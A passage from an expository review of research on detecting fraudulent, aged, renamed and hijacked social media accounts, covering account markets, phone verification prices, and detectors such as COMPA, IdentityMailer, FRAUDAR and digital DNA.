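With 200 addresses in each half and three in common, this method gives an estimate of about 10,100 addresses. The largest seller had around 21,800 and the tenth largest about 4,400. The researchers believe many of these addresses belonged to other people's infected computers. Blocking the address used by one spam account would therefore catch few of the others.

### The price of a year

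The seller of the 323-day-old accounts charged four cents each, the median price across all sellers. Two sellers of accounts less than a day old charged one to three cents. So more than ten months of age added at most three cents to the price, and perhaps nothing, because the accounts also differed in other ways. For instance, accounts with a confirmed e-mail address cost an average of 1.7 cents more than accounts without one.

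Aged accounts were cheap because storing an account costs almost nothing. The main expense is the accounts that the platform suspends while the seller waits. If registering an account costs c and a share s of accounts survives, each surviving account costs c/s. At the 8% loss that Thomas and colleagues measured, that is c/0.92, or about 9% more than a fresh account. At the careless sellers' 57% loss, it is 2.3 times as much. A platform can therefore raise the cost of aged accounts by finding idle ones, but it can't do much about the waiting itself, since a seller can age a thousand accounts at once.

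The $1,550 bid that Yang and colleagues had cited would have bought more than 38,000 accounts at the median bulk price. Unlike the bulk accounts, the expensive account came with an audience, but its follower count explains little of the price. At the 2011 rates, 1,390 bought followers would have cost between $7 and $68, so an operator could have put together an aged account with the same follower count for less than $70. The bidder was presumably paying for real readers or for the account's name. A detector that uses only age and follower count could not distinguish the two accounts.

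The bulk prices are good evidence that accounts aged for months were cheap, but the oldest accounts in the sample were about a year old. Accounts aged for three or five years may have cost more.

### Detecting accounts at registration

Even when an account is idle, a platform can examine how it was registered. Thomas and colleagues built a classifier that looked for traces of the sellers' registration software, starting with names. It reduced each name, user name and e-mail address to a sequence of character types, such as a capital, some lower-case letters and a digit. It also recorded whether parts of the name recurred in the user name, and which e-mail provider the account used. It treated any structure shared by at least ten accounts from one seller as a pattern.

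Real people can have names that fit a pattern, so to match, a new account also had to resemble the seller's accounts in how it signed up. Legitimate users tend to import contacts or open the beginners' tutorial, while the sellers' scripts skipped most of these steps. An account did not match if it triggered any event outside the seller's usual set. The classifier also compared the browser's description of itself and the time between Twitter showing the sign-up form and receiving it back, which was at most a second for one seller's software.

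The researchers ran the classifier over all accounts registered on Twitter in the previous year, and several million matched. They checked 200 accounts for each seller's pattern by hand and estimated a precision of 99.99%. The classifier detected 95% of the purchased accounts, but the researchers had derived the patterns from those same accounts, so this rate is weak evidence of how well it would detect accounts from other sellers. In typical months, the 27 sellers supplied 10% to 20% of the accounts Twitter later suspended for spam, so even perfect detection of their accounts would have missed most spam accounts.

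To test how long a pattern lasted, the researchers derived patterns from the purchases up to a given date and tried them on all of a seller's accounts. For one seller, patterns from two purchases recognised nearly every account it sold during the study. Several other sellers changed their registration methods at about the same time, around October and January, which suggests that they shared software or resold each other's accounts.

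The sellers made none of these changes in response to the classifier, which they had never encountered. Thomas and colleagues state that they applied it only to past registrations because they did not design it to stay accurate against sellers who adapt. Old accounts are more exposed to this kind of detection than new ones, because a seller can slow down the form-filling script for the next batch but cannot change how earlier accounts signed up, before the seller knew what to hide.

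### The market two weeks later

Twitter then suspended 95% of the accounts that the 27 sellers had registered, including many that spammers had already bought. The owners of only 0.08% of the suspended accounts asked for reinstatement, and Twitter's staff judged 93% of those requests fraudulent. The researchers calculated a precision of 99.9942% from these figures. They assumed that every legitimate user who lost an account complained, but people who had stopped using their accounts would have had little reason to.

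Right after the suspensions, the researchers ordered accounts from the ten sellers they believed had the largest stocks. Of the 14,067 accounts they received, 90% were already suspended. One seller told them that "all of the stock got suspended" and that the other sellers had the same problem. Two weeks later the researchers bought 6,879 more accounts, and only 54% of these were suspended.

Prices did not rise noticeably, but buyers paid more for each working account. If a buyer pays four cents per account and gets no replacements, a working one costs 40 cents when 90% are dead and about nine cents when 54% are. The sellers had recovered by registering new accounts, so for a while the accounts they sold were not as old. To keep disrupting the sellers, Twitter would have had to run such a classifier on new registrations and update it whenever they changed their software. Thomas and colleagues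 were working with the company on this when they published.

### Did old spam accounts change their behaviour?

An account can reach an old age while staying active. For *Badly Evolved?*, Alfifi and Caverlee had access to all 9.3 billion Arabic posts on Twitter from 2015. Twitter suspended about 90% of the spam accounts within 40 days of their creation, but some lasted much longer. Alfifi and Caverlee studied 17,909 accounts that had been active in at least six months of that year before Twitter suspended them, to find out whether they were "sleeper cells" that had behaved normally until an operator activated them.

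Some of the evidence supported this. Towards the end of their lives, the accounts repeated themselves more and other users mentioned them more often. But they posted about the same topics from month to month, and their language was less varied than that of legitimate users from the start. Most of the accounts had apparently been recognisable all along, since a classifier that used only the first tenth of each account's life had an accuracy of 82% and an AUC of 0.90, compared with 85% and 0.93 when it used the whole life.

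Such a classifier would still be hard to use, because it would wrongly flag 18% of legitimate users if its errors fall evenly on spam and legitimate accounts, which Alfifi and Caverlee tested in equal numbers. They also selected only accounts that had posted in six different months, which excluded accounts like those Thomas and colleagues had bought, which lay idle for months. The result shows that many spam accounts grew old because enforcement was lax, but it does not rule out that others were left idle before being used for spam.

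### Phone verification and what it costs now

Twitter did not require a phone number in 2013. When it showed new users a puzzle meant to stop scripts, the sellers failed 92% of their attempts, but failures were cheap, so they kept trying. A phone check costs more to pass because somebody has to supply a number that can receive a code. The same sellers charged about $0.10 for a Facebook account without a verified phone number and $0.45 to $1.50 for an account with one.

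Google found a year later that this protection can weaken. For *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues bought 2,217 phone-verified Google accounts at $85 to $500 per thousand. Google disabled 68% of them within a month. Over eight months, the price of the cheaper accounts fell by 30% to 40% because sellers had found a supply of free internet phone numbers. After Google blocked or restricted such numbers, the price returned to its earlier level. A falling price can therefore warn a platform that a defence is failing, even when its detectors flag nothing unusual.

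Most large platforms now require a code sent by text message. In December 2025, the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of what sellers charge to pass this check. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok and $0.08 for Meta. On X, the phone check alone costs more than twice what an account cost in 2013.

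These prices cover a single verification, and an operator still has to create the account and keep it active. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another, largely because platforms have learned to recognise numbers that don't belong to a physical SIM card.

The price also depends on the country. Across platforms, a verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo identification, but $0.26 in the United States and $0.08 in Russia. An operator can register a Facebook or Instagram account in a cheap country and use it anywhere, so the high price in Japan does less to protect users there on those platforms. On WhatsApp and Telegram, other users can see the number's country, so an operator who wants to look local has to pay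 the local price.

Phone verification makes every new account more expensive, but once an account has passed the check, leaving it idle for a year costs no more than it did in 2013, unless the platform asks for the number again. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) found that sellers on hidden markets still advertise whether an account is aged.

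### Old accounts under new names

Beluri and colleagues mainly studied public marketplaces, where sellers offer accounts one at a time, often with an existing audience. Between February and June 2024 they collected 38,253 listings from 11 sites. The median asking price was $17 for an X account, $14 for Facebook, $298 for Instagram and $759 for YouTube. Some asking prices were unrealistic, with 345 accounts listed at more than $20,000.

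The X accounts listed with a follower count had a median of 3,077 followers. Dividing the median price by that number gives about half a cent per follower, close to the lowest price for bought followers in 2011. The comparison is rough because the two medians come from different sets of listings, but it suggests that many of these followers were worth little more than fake ones. Of the accounts whose profiles Beluri and colleagues could see, more than 70% had been created in the previous three and a half years.

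Buyers of aged accounts usually want an account's history but not its identity. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (2020) describes accounts that changed their name, description and location all at once but kept their followers. Some had first lain dormant and deleted their old posts. The account's age also stays the same after the change, although a different operation now runs it.

*Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025) used YouTube's permanent channel identifiers to follow channels through a sale. Of 4,641 channels tracked that were listed on one marketplace between October 2024 and March 2025, 1,024 took on an unrelated name and title. These channels had 193 million subscribers between them. Half of the channels that changed their handle did so within about a month of the listing. On average they kept gaining subscribers afterwards, so most of the audience either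 did not notice the change or did not mind it.

After the change, 53% of the channels carried what Cuevas and colleagues call policy-sensitive content, such as political news, gambling or cryptocurrency promotion. They did not check whether the videos broke any rules, so this figure is not a spam rate. About 85% of the listed channels were still online after 200 days, and the renamed ones disappeared no faster than the others. Beluri and colleagues reported that about 19% of the X accounts they could see had gone inactive. That count includes accounts whose owners had deleted or renamed them, so it overstates the number that X had blocked.

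The practice also occurs outside marketplaces. Cuevas and colleagues sampled 1.4 million channels at random from an analytics site and estimate that about 0.25% switched identity in the first three months of 2025. That share is small, but the site covers more than 68 million channels.

Bulk sellers in 2013 offered old accounts with no past activity, and a detector could look for that absence. A renamed account has a real history of activity, which makes account-history features less reliable, including those that a 2026 spam classifier depends on. The break in that history can still reveal the account. Cuevas and colleagues found that channels changed their handle, title and description over about 36 hours, which a platform could watch for. The oldest video on a renamed marketplace channel was also, on average, less than a sixth as old as the oldest on an ordinary channel, perhaps because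 the new owners had deleted earlier videos. Facebook logs old names and tells the followers of popular pages when a name changes, and Reddit does not allow name changes.

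## Hijacked accounts and the cover of a real history, from 2013

A hijacked account keeps both its name and its history, so it lacks the sudden break that can reveal a renamed account. The owner may still be using it, and the thief adds only the spam. If an account has 200 posts without links and a thief adds ten with links, 4.8% of its posts contain links, which is unremarkable. A detector can still look for the change from the owner's behaviour to the thief's.

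Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, in *COMPA* (2013), tested a detector built for fraudulent accounts on 94,272 Twitter accounts that their own system, COMPA, had identified as hijacked. The detector, based on the 2010 work of Stringhini, Kruegel and Vigna, flagged 152. The researchers found that 52 of these were fraudulent accounts that COMPA had mistaken for hijacked ones. The other 100, about one in a thousand of the accounts tested, were hijacked accounts whose owners had posted so little that the spam dominated.

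When an account is hijacked, the platform has to notify the owner, reset the password and help the owner regain access. If it confuses hijacked and fraudulent accounts, it either deletes a real person's account or offers recovery to a spammer. Three months after the COMPA study, 76% of the suspicious posts had disappeared, but Twitter had suspended only 0.6% of the accounts that sent them. The share was about the same among accounts COMPA had not flagged.

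### A profile of past behaviour

COMPA builds a profile from an account's recent posts and needs at least ten. It records the hour of each post, the application that sent it, its language, its hashtags, the websites it links to and the users it addresses. On Facebook it also records whether the recipient belongs to the same local network. It then scores each new post on every feature, from 0 (normal) to 1 (highly unusual).

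Some features, such as language, have a value in every post. A value the account has never used scores 1, and one at least as common as the average value scores 0. Anything in between scores 1 − f, where f is the share of past posts with that value. Egele and colleagues give the example of a user with twelve posts in English and nine in German, an average of 10.5 per language. A new English post scores 0, a Russian one scores 1, and a German one scores 1 − 9/21 = 0.57.

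Other features, such as links, are missing from many posts. A link to a familiar website scores 0, and a link to a new one scores the share of past posts that had no link. For someone who includes a link in one post out of ten, a link to a new website scores 0.9. An account that always posts links scores 0 for a link to any website, so the feature does not protect it.

COMPA's final anomaly score is a weighted sum of six features. Egele and colleagues learned the weights from 5,236 labelled Twitter posts, of which only 94 were malicious. The sending application had a weight of 3.3, the addressed users 1.4, and the other four features less than 1 each. The application accounts for 44% of the total weight, so COMPA depends heavily on a thief using a different application from the victim. Lowd and Meek had found that a filter with a few very large weights could be evaded with fewer changes.

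### Grouping similar posts

Ordinary people also change their habits, for instance when they buy a new phone. When Egele and colleagues checked the latest posts of 64,368 random users, 4% did not match the user's behavioral profile. They were collecting about 15 million posts a day, so flagging every such post would have produced about 600,000 alarms a day, nearly all of them false.

COMPA therefore looks for several accounts that start to behave unusually while sending similar posts. It groups posts from the same hour that share four consecutive words or link to the same page. A group of n posts is suspicious if the share of posts that break their senders' profiles is above

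max(0.1, 0.82 − 0.005n).

In a group of ten posts, the limit is 77%, so at least eight must fail to match their accounts' profiles. The limit falls to 32% in a group of 100 and to 10% in groups of 144 or more. When a group reaches its limit, COMPA labels every account in it as hijacked, including those whose own post looked normal. Imitating one victim perfectly therefore doesn't help a thief if the same text stands out on enough other accounts. COMPA exempts applications that many people have used for a long time, to avoid flagging users of fitness trackers and similar services that post near-identical messages for everyone.

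Between May and August 2011, COMPA flagged 343,229 Twitter accounts when grouping posts by wording. Egele and colleagues checked the groups by hand and counted 3.6% of these accounts as errors, which gives a precision of 96.4%. The true error share may be lower, because they counted every group with posts in a non-Latin script as an error.

The detection rate is much less certain. In the sample of 64,368 users, Egele and colleagues inspected posts that did not fit the user's profile and found no hijacking that COMPA had missed. They did not inspect the 96% of posts that fitted, which would include any successful imitations. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2015), the extended version, cites the earlier analysis for "roughly 4% false negatives". In the 2013 paper, however, 4% was the share of random posts that did not fit a profile,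 which does not measure missed hijackings.

In a separate check, Egele and colleagues compared 2.4 million links from one day of Twitter posts with five blacklists and found 79 posts with a listed link. Of these, 41 appeared to come from hijacked accounts. COMPA had missed them, mostly because Twitter's limits on data requests had kept it from examining small groups. The researchers estimated that it would have caught 40 with full access. The remaining post linked to a phishing page but matched the account owner's habits. The result is encouraging, but it covers only links already on a blacklist.

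### A false report from the Associated Press

Grouping does not help when a hijacker needs only one post. On 23 April 2013, somebody took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely announced that an explosion at the White House had injured President Obama. More than 3,000 users shared the post before it was removed, and the S&P 500 share index fell by about 1%, temporarily losing $136 billion in value.

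Egele and colleagues tested whether the profile alone would have exposed the false post. The news agency normally posted through a publishing tool and linked to the story, but the false post came from Twitter's website and had no link. Only its hour and language matched the profile, and COMPA flagged it. The researchers had set the threshold so that COMPA would catch this incident and three similar ones, so this was not an independent test.

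At that threshold, 28 of the 78 accounts belonging to news outlets and popular websites had no false alarms in their last 100 posts. The Associated Press was one of the 28, while The Guardian had 47 false alarms. Egele and colleagues suspect that several people with different habits ran accounts like The Guardian's.

In July 2013 the restaurant chain Chipotle faked a hijacking of its own account for publicity by publishing twelve strange posts. COMPA correctly raised no alarm, since the posts came through the usual application and differed from the account's behavioral profile only in not addressing anyone. But this also means that their strange content barely affected COMPA's result. Egele and colleagues observe that to go unnoticed, a real thief would have had to take over the chain's publishing tool as well.

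### What imitation would cost the thief

A thief who knows a victim's history can post at the usual hour, in the usual language, about familiar topics and to familiar people. Egele and colleagues considered the other two features, the sending application and the links, much harder to imitate. Twitter attaches the application's name, so a thief imitating an iPhone user would have to log in to the victim's account from a real iPhone. To match the links, the thief would have to place the malicious page on a website that the victim had linked to before.

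Even the easier features become hard to imitate across thousands of victims. The thief has to collect each victim's posts, which platforms slow down by limiting automated access. Waiting to post at each victim's usual hour delays the campaign and gives the platform time to react. Keeping to each victim's topics prevents the thief from pushing one term on all the accounts. Imitation is easier with fewer victims, so a campaign against a few people is harder to detect.

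A thief could also vary the wording and links so that COMPA does not group the posts. Egele and colleagues suggest comparing the pages the links finally lead to. They tested neither kind of evasion, so their case for COMPA's robustness rests on reasoning about the effort evasion would take.

### Imitating an e-mail sender

In *That Ain't You*, Stringhini and Thonnard (2014) did test imitation, but on e-mail. Their system, IdentityMailer, is meant to protect companies when a thief takes over an employee's mailbox and writes to colleagues from it, for example to ask for a confidential report. It compares each outgoing message with the sender's earlier mail. If the message looks unusual, the sender has to confirm their identity, perhaps with a code sent to their phone.

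IdentityMailer learns how a person's e-mails differ from other people's. It uses hundreds of common words such as "although", the time of sending, the recipients, and habits such as adding a signature. Stringhini and Thonnard trained it on 126,075 e-mails from 148 employees of the energy company Enron. They tested it on real attack e-mails, treating each one as if every employee in turn had sent it. For employees with 1,000 earlier e-mails, it stopped about 90% of the attacks.

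For the imitation test, they altered the features of 546 targeted phishing e-mails to match each employee's most common habits.

| Habits imitated | Change in share of attacks that passed (percentage points) | Employees for whom it helped the thief | Employees for whom it backfired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to a colleague | −0.3 | 0 | 5 |
| Busiest day and hour | +3.4 | 63 | 81 |
| 20 most common words | +5.0 | 50 | 91 |
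| Busiest time, most frequent contact and 20 words | +8.4 | 78 | 65 |

Under the best combination, IdentityMailer still stopped 82% of the attacks sent in the name of an employee with 1,000 earlier e-mails, but the share that got through rose from about 10% to 18%. Imitation often backfired because the thief can read the victim's sent mail but not everyone else's, and so knows which words the victim uses often but not which of them are unusual in the company. Copying a habit that everybody shares gains nothing and can make the remaining differences stand out.

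This advantage may not carry over to social platforms, where a thief can read other users' public posts and work out how the victim differs from them. The test was also fairly mild, because the simulated thief copied a few habits and did not search for changes that would lower the score. Altering a list of features also does not show that someone could write a convincing e-mail with those features. Stringhini and Thonnard concede that a thief with access to many mailboxes in the company might be able to rebuild the classifier and evade it.

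The protection takes some of employees' time. With a history of 1,000 e-mails, IdentityMailer required an identity check for one genuine message in 12. At 33 e-mails a day, which Stringhini and Thonnard cite as typical for office workers, that means nearly three checks a day. After 8,000 e-mails the rate fell to one in 58. Relying on writing style alone would have raised the rate at 1,000 e-mails to 22%, because many e-mails are too short to show a style. Tweets, then limited to 140 characters, were also short.

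### Fourteen million hijackings that somebody noticed

The largest count of hijacked accounts comes from Thomas, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Consequences of Connectivity*. Between January and October 2013 they collected 8.7 billion tweets from 168 million users, an estimated 61% of all tweets with links. They grouped tweets with similar text or the same link, merged groups whose senders overlapped, and kept the groups with at least 2,000 senders.

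A large group of similar tweets might be a popular joke, spam from hijacked accounts or spam from fraudulent ones. To tell these apart, Thomas and colleagues looked up a sample of 1,000 tweets and 1,000 senders from each group a month after the collection ended. If Twitter had suspended many of the senders, the accounts were probably fraudulent. If many tweets had disappeared but the senders remained, the accounts were probably hijacked, because owners tend to delete the spam once they notice it. If most of the tweets and senders remained, the group was probably harmless. A classifier that also used details such as the number of languages among the senders agreed with manual labels 99.4% of the time.

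This method found 13.9 million hijacked and 4.7 million fraudulent accounts. The hijacked accounts sent 81 million spam tweets and the fraudulent ones 44 million. The hijacked accounts had a median age of 1.5 years when the study first recorded them, similar to that of ordinary users' accounts. Half of the fraudulent accounts were less than a month old, even though sellers let some accounts age before selling them.

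The method misses hijackings that nobody noticed. If neither the owners nor Twitter removed the spam, the group looked harmless, and the classifier was also biased towards "harmless" in ambiguous cases. Thieves who imitated their victims well would therefore be missing from the 13.9 million. Small campaigns and spam sent without links or in private messages would also be missing.

The total also depends on what counts as hijacking. About 3.7 million of the accounts, or 27%, belonged to schemes that promised followers in return for access to the account, then used it to advertise and to follow paying customers. Some members may have joined willingly, but Thomas and colleagues include them because they lost control over what their accounts posted.

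The median hijacking lasted one day, and 90% lasted fewer than five. Thomas and colleagues counted only the days on which an account sent spam, so a thief who had held the password for months could appear as a one-day hijacking. After the spam stopped, 21% of the victims never posted again, compared with 3% of random users, although this correlation does not prove that the hijacking drove them away.

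Some of the results bear on the feature COMPA weighted most heavily, the application used to send a post. Third-party applications sent 70% of the spam from hijacked accounts, and these would often have differed from the application the owner normally used. But 98% of the weight-loss advertisements, which were posted from the accounts of 4.8 million victims, came through Twitter's own website and apps. Many owners posted that way too, so the sending application would often have looked normal. Thomas and colleagues also objected that travel or a new application can change an innocent user's behaviour, and that keeping a profile for every account takes a lot of resources.

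### Later uses of past behaviour

*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that measures how an account's behaviour changes, without needing a profile of favourite websites or applications. The method writes the account's activity as a string of symbols for actions such as posting, replying and pausing. One version cuts the string into segments of four, compares each segment with everything before it, and uses the distribution of the differences as features. Ordinary people's accounts mostly changed a little from segment to segment. Some bots hardly changed at all, while others changed drastically, possibly because their operators had given them a new purpose.

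Ariyarathne and colleagues tested this on automated accounts and coordinated campaigns but not on hijacked accounts. Those would probably be harder to find this way, because ten spam posts after 200 ordinary ones would fill only about three of more than fifty segments, too few to change the distribution much. COMPA checks each new post separately, so a long history does not dilute the evidence.

Past behaviour can also help to predict which accounts thieves will take over. Halawa, Ripeanu and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasting Suspicious Account Activity at Large-Scale Online Service Providers*, reasoned that people who are careless about phishing may have recognisable habits. Using login records from a provider with hundreds of millions of users, they trained a classifier on accounts that the provider later flagged as suspicious. They left a gap between the logins and the flagging so that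 the classifier would not learn from accounts already under a thief's control.

From one week of logins, the classifier identified 50.6% of the accounts that the provider flagged over the following month, with a false positive rate of 0.49% and a precision of 18.3%. These figures imply that the provider flagged only about 0.2% of accounts, so an account on the classifier's list was more than 80 times as likely to be flagged as an average one. But about four out of five accounts on the list were not flagged that month, so the list could justify extra login checks but not suspensions. A thief cannot evade this prediction by imitating the owner, because it relies on what the owner did before the theft. However, the labels again omit hijackings that the provider never noticed, and if the gap between the logins and the flagging was too short, some apparent predictions were late detections of accounts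 already hijacked.

### Recipients who do not know each other

A thief who uses a hijacked account to reach strangers leaves traces in the account's connections. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2013) studied this in *SocialWatch*, using data on 682 million users of Hotmail, Microsoft's e-mail service. They treated two users as friends if each had sent the other at least two e-mails. For each account, they then calculated the share of recipients who were connected to other recipients through such friendships, ignoring connections through the account itself. If a user writes to ten people and six of them are connected to others among the ten in this way, the share is 0.6.

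Among legitimate accounts, this share was spread fairly evenly between 0 and 1, but among known hijacked accounts it was mostly close to 0. A second feature was the average number of friendship links separating the recipients, which was typically about 7 for legitimate accounts and about 12 for hijacked ones.

Using these features and the number of recipients, SocialWatch found 54.6% of the known hijacked accounts and 1.23 million others that the provider had not identified. The provider checked a sample of the new ones and found suspicious activity, and within a year users or content filters had reported most of them. Huang and colleagues give a false detection rate of 2%, which they define as the share of flagged accounts that are legitimate. But their graph counts all the new accounts as false detections, which would make that share 63%. The 2% must therefore have a different basis, and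 it is hard to compare with COMPA's error rate.

The hijacked accounts that SocialWatch missed had connections like those of legitimate users. Huang and colleagues suggest that the thieves were stealthier or had not yet started to send spam. A thief who writes only to the victim's usual contacts would leave the account's connections unchanged, and those contacts are also the people most likely to trust the message.

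### FRAUDAR's guarantee

Thieves also use hijacked accounts to supply followers, as in the follower schemes of 2013. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016) designed an algorithm, *FRAUDAR*, to find groups of accounts that follow the same paying customers. They assumed that the operators know the whole follow graph and how the detector works, and can make their accounts follow any number of honest accounts as camouflage. A hijacked account already has this camouflage because its owner follows real friends and celebrities.

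FRAUDAR measures how dense a group is. In the simplest version, the density of a set S of followers and followed accounts is

g(S) = (number of follows within S) / (number of accounts in S).

If 100 hijacked accounts all follow the same 20 customers, the group has 2,000 follows among 120 accounts, a density of 16.7 follows per account. The owners' other follows go to accounts outside the group, so they don't change the density, however many there are. They do lower the share of each account's follows that go to customers, so a detector based on that share would find a much weaker signal.

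FRAUDAR starts with the entire graph and removes one account at a time, because checking every possible group would take too long. At each step it removes the account whose removal leaves the highest density, and at the end it returns the densest set it found along the way. Hooi and colleagues prove that this set is at least half as dense as the densest set in the graph. If FRAUDAR returns a set with a density of 10, no group in the graph has a density above 20, with or without hijacked accounts. The group in the example could still exist, but one in which 200 accounts all follow 50 customers could not, because its density would be 40.

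The guarantee covers only the density of the returned set, not whether its accounts are fraudulent, and a close community of fans can be dense too. On a Twitter graph from 2009, FRAUDAR returned a set of 4,031 by 4,313 accounts with 68% of all possible follows between them. Schaffhauser (2016), in *Carnegie Mellon Algorithm Uncovers Online Social Site Fraudsters*, reports that the researchers labelled 57% of the followers and 40% of the followed accounts in it as fraudulent, compared with 12% and 25% in control groups. The set was clearly suspicious, but suspending all of it might have punished many innocent users. If some of the followers were hijacked, it would be fairer to remove the paid follows and return the accounts to their owners.

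The guarantee also leaves room for operators who spread their follows thinly across many accounts. Suppose the operator in the example uses 1,000 hijacked accounts and has each follow only two of the 20 customers. Every customer still gains 100 followers, but the density drops from 16.7 to just under 2, which many ordinary groups exceed. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports that FRAUDAR is vulnerable to this kind of evasion. The tactic requires many more accounts, which is a serious expense for an operator who has to buy them but a smaller one for a thief who already controls a million.

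## Social spambots and the turn to group detection, 2017 to 2019

FRAUDAR compares accounts with one another because a hijacked account can look entirely normal on its own. By 2017 some researchers believed that operators could build equally convincing accounts from scratch, and that detectors would have to look for groups to find these too. Most of their evidence came from three campaigns on Twitter.

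### Three campaigns

In 2014 a candidate for mayor of Rome hired a marketing firm that ran almost 1,000 automated accounts. Each account had a stolen photograph, an invented biography and thousands of followers, most of them real people. The accounts posted a few times a day, mainly quotations, songs and videos, and some users replied to them as if they were human. But every account retweeted each of the candidate's posts within minutes.

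In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) studied 991 of these accounts, along with 3,457 other social spambots that promoted a mobile app and 464 that advertised products on Amazon. The app and Amazon groups mixed their spam with harmless posts. For comparison, the researchers included 3,474 people who had answered a question sent to them on Twitter, several sets of older, simpler spambots, and fake followers bought in 2013. They waited years, then checked which accounts still existed.

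| Accounts | Still on Twitter | Suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 96.5% | 0.1% |
| Political retweeters | 95.2% | 4.6% |
| App promoters | 96.1% | 3.8% |
| Amazon spammers | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| Spammers from Yang and colleagues' training set | 88.9% | 8.6% |
| Accounts posting scam links | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Bought followers | 25.4% | 73.5% |

The social spambots survived about as well as real people. But most of Yang and colleagues' spammers also survived, even though their accounts dated from 2009 on average. The contrast between 1% and 95% therefore exaggerates how much spambots had changed. Survival also doesn't prove that Twitter failed to recognise the accounts. The company may have decided that retweeting a politician or linking to Amazon did not justify suspension, while a scam link clearly did.

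### Judging accounts one at a time

Cresci and colleagues paid 247 Twitter users to classify accounts, with three people judging each one, to test whether people could recognise social spambots. The majority verdict was right for about 92% of the genuine accounts and 91% of a set of older spambots that advertised jobs, but only 24% of the social spambots. The researchers kept only participants who had passed a test that included older spambots, which somewhat inflates the 91% and makes the 24% more striking.

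The researchers then tested five detectors on the political retweeters and the Amazon spammers, each group mixed with genuine users. BotOrNot, a public service later renamed Botometer, used more than 1,000 features of each account. Yang and colleagues' detector, which was designed to resist evasion, had caught 85% of the spammers in their own data. These two classify each account separately, as the human participants did. The other three look for similar accounts and need no labelled examples: one by Miller and colleagues, one by Ahmed and Abulaish, and Cresci and colleagues' own method, digital DNA.

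| Detector | Political retweeters caught | False positive rate | Amazon spammers caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 8% | 8% | 51% | 8% |
| BotOrNot | 21% | 8% | 95% | 8% |
| Yang and colleagues | 17% | 14% | 41% | 15% |
| Miller and colleagues | 36% | 30% | 31% | 35% |
| Ahmed and Abulaish, modified | 94% | 6% | 94% | 9% |
| Digital DNA | 97% | 2% | 86% | 0% |

(For BotOrNot's second false positive rate, the paper prints figures that amount to 1.9%, but its precision and accuracy fit 8.2%, so two digits were probably swapped.)

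Yang and colleagues' detector flagged 17% of the political retweeters and 14% of the genuine users, which is barely better than chance. Cresci and colleagues concluded that improving such detectors would not be enough. An operator can make the age, followers and posts of every account convincing, but a thousand accounts hired to promote a candidate must all promote that candidate, because that is the service the operator sells. However good each disguise is, "a large enough group of spambots will still leave traces of automation". Detectors therefore have to look for behavior shared across accounts to catch spambots that look genuine individually.

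This is a strong argument, but the results support only part of it. BotOrNot caught 95% of the Amazon spammers without comparing accounts with one another, so some social spambots could be detected individually. BotOrNot and Yang and colleagues' detector had both learned from spammers of earlier years. Their failure on the political accounts shows that they did not work on a new kind of spambot, but it does not show that no detector could recognise such an account individually.

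Comparing accounts was not sufficient either. Miller and colleagues' detector compared them but still failed, because 95 of its 126 features came from the text of posts, and the spambots' quotations and retweets read like anyone else's. Ahmed and Abulaish's method, published in 2013, used only seven features of links, hashtags, mentions and retweets. It succeeded after Cresci and colleagues replaced its grouping algorithm, which had put all the accounts into a single group.

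The labels also favoured group detection, because Cresci and colleagues identified the social spambots by comparing every account with the others and looking for common behaviour. They labelled about half of the candidate's retweeters as spambots this way and left the rest out of the tests. The excluded accounts may have included real supporters and spambots whose behaviour varied more, and both would have been harder to classify than the accounts that remained.

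### Digital DNA

Digital DNA represents an account's history as a string of letters, one for each action, in order. In the simplest version, A stands for an original post, C for a reply and T for a retweet. *Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017) describes how to find spambots by looking for the longest unbroken run of letters that several accounts share. Accounts that run on the same program tend to do the same things in the same order, so they share long runs.

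Suppose three invented accounts have the following histories:

| Account | Last ten actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | ATTATTACAT |
| 2 | CATTATTAAC |
| 3 | AACACCATAA |

The longest run shared by at least two accounts is the seven-letter ATTATTA, which appears in accounts 1 and 2 but begins one action later in account 2. Account 3 shares no more than three letters in a row with either of them, and the longest run found in all three is CAT. The detector finds the steepest drop in the length of the longest shared run as the number of accounts grows. Here that drop, from seven letters to three, comes when the third account is added, so the detector labels accounts 1 and 2 spambots and account 3 genuine. Half of account 1's actions are retweets, but that alone would be no reason to suspect it.

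Ten actions are too few for a real test because short runs match by chance. Real histories can contain up to 3,200 actions. In two random strings of 2,000 letters, with all three letters equally common, the longest shared run would typically be about 14 letters (2 log₃ 2,000). A shared run of several hundred would be very hard to explain by chance.

How well the method works depends on what the letters stand for. *DNA-inspired online behavioral modeling and its application to spambot detection* (2016), which introduced the method, also tried letters for a post's contents, such as a link or a hashtag. These separated the Amazon spammers from real people less well than the letters for posts, replies and retweets.

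Long shared runs can also arise without coordination. If two unconnected people retweet almost all the time, both their histories will contain long runs of T. An experiment in *Social Fingerprinting* suggests that this accounts for some of the method's success. To test whether operators could evade detection by randomising the order of their accounts' actions, Cresci and colleagues shuffled each spambot's history 1,000 times. The shared runs became shorter but remained much longer than those of genuine users, because each spambot tended to favour one type of action. Cresci and colleagues reasonably count this as resistance to evasion, but a detector could measure an account's preference for one action without comparing it with other accounts.

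Half the accounts in the test sets were spambots, a much higher share than on Twitter as a whole. When the researchers reduced the share of spambots in a set of 5,000 accounts from 10% to 1%, the detector performed worse. They mostly expect people to use the method on smaller collections, such as the accounts that retweet a hashtag or take part in an election campaign, where spambots can be much more common. But in a campaign, the detector has to tell spambots from real supporters, who also retweet the candidate often. The genuine accounts in the tests belonged to people who had answered an unrelated question, so the tests did not show how many enthusiastic supporters the method would flag.

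### Groups that evolve a disguise

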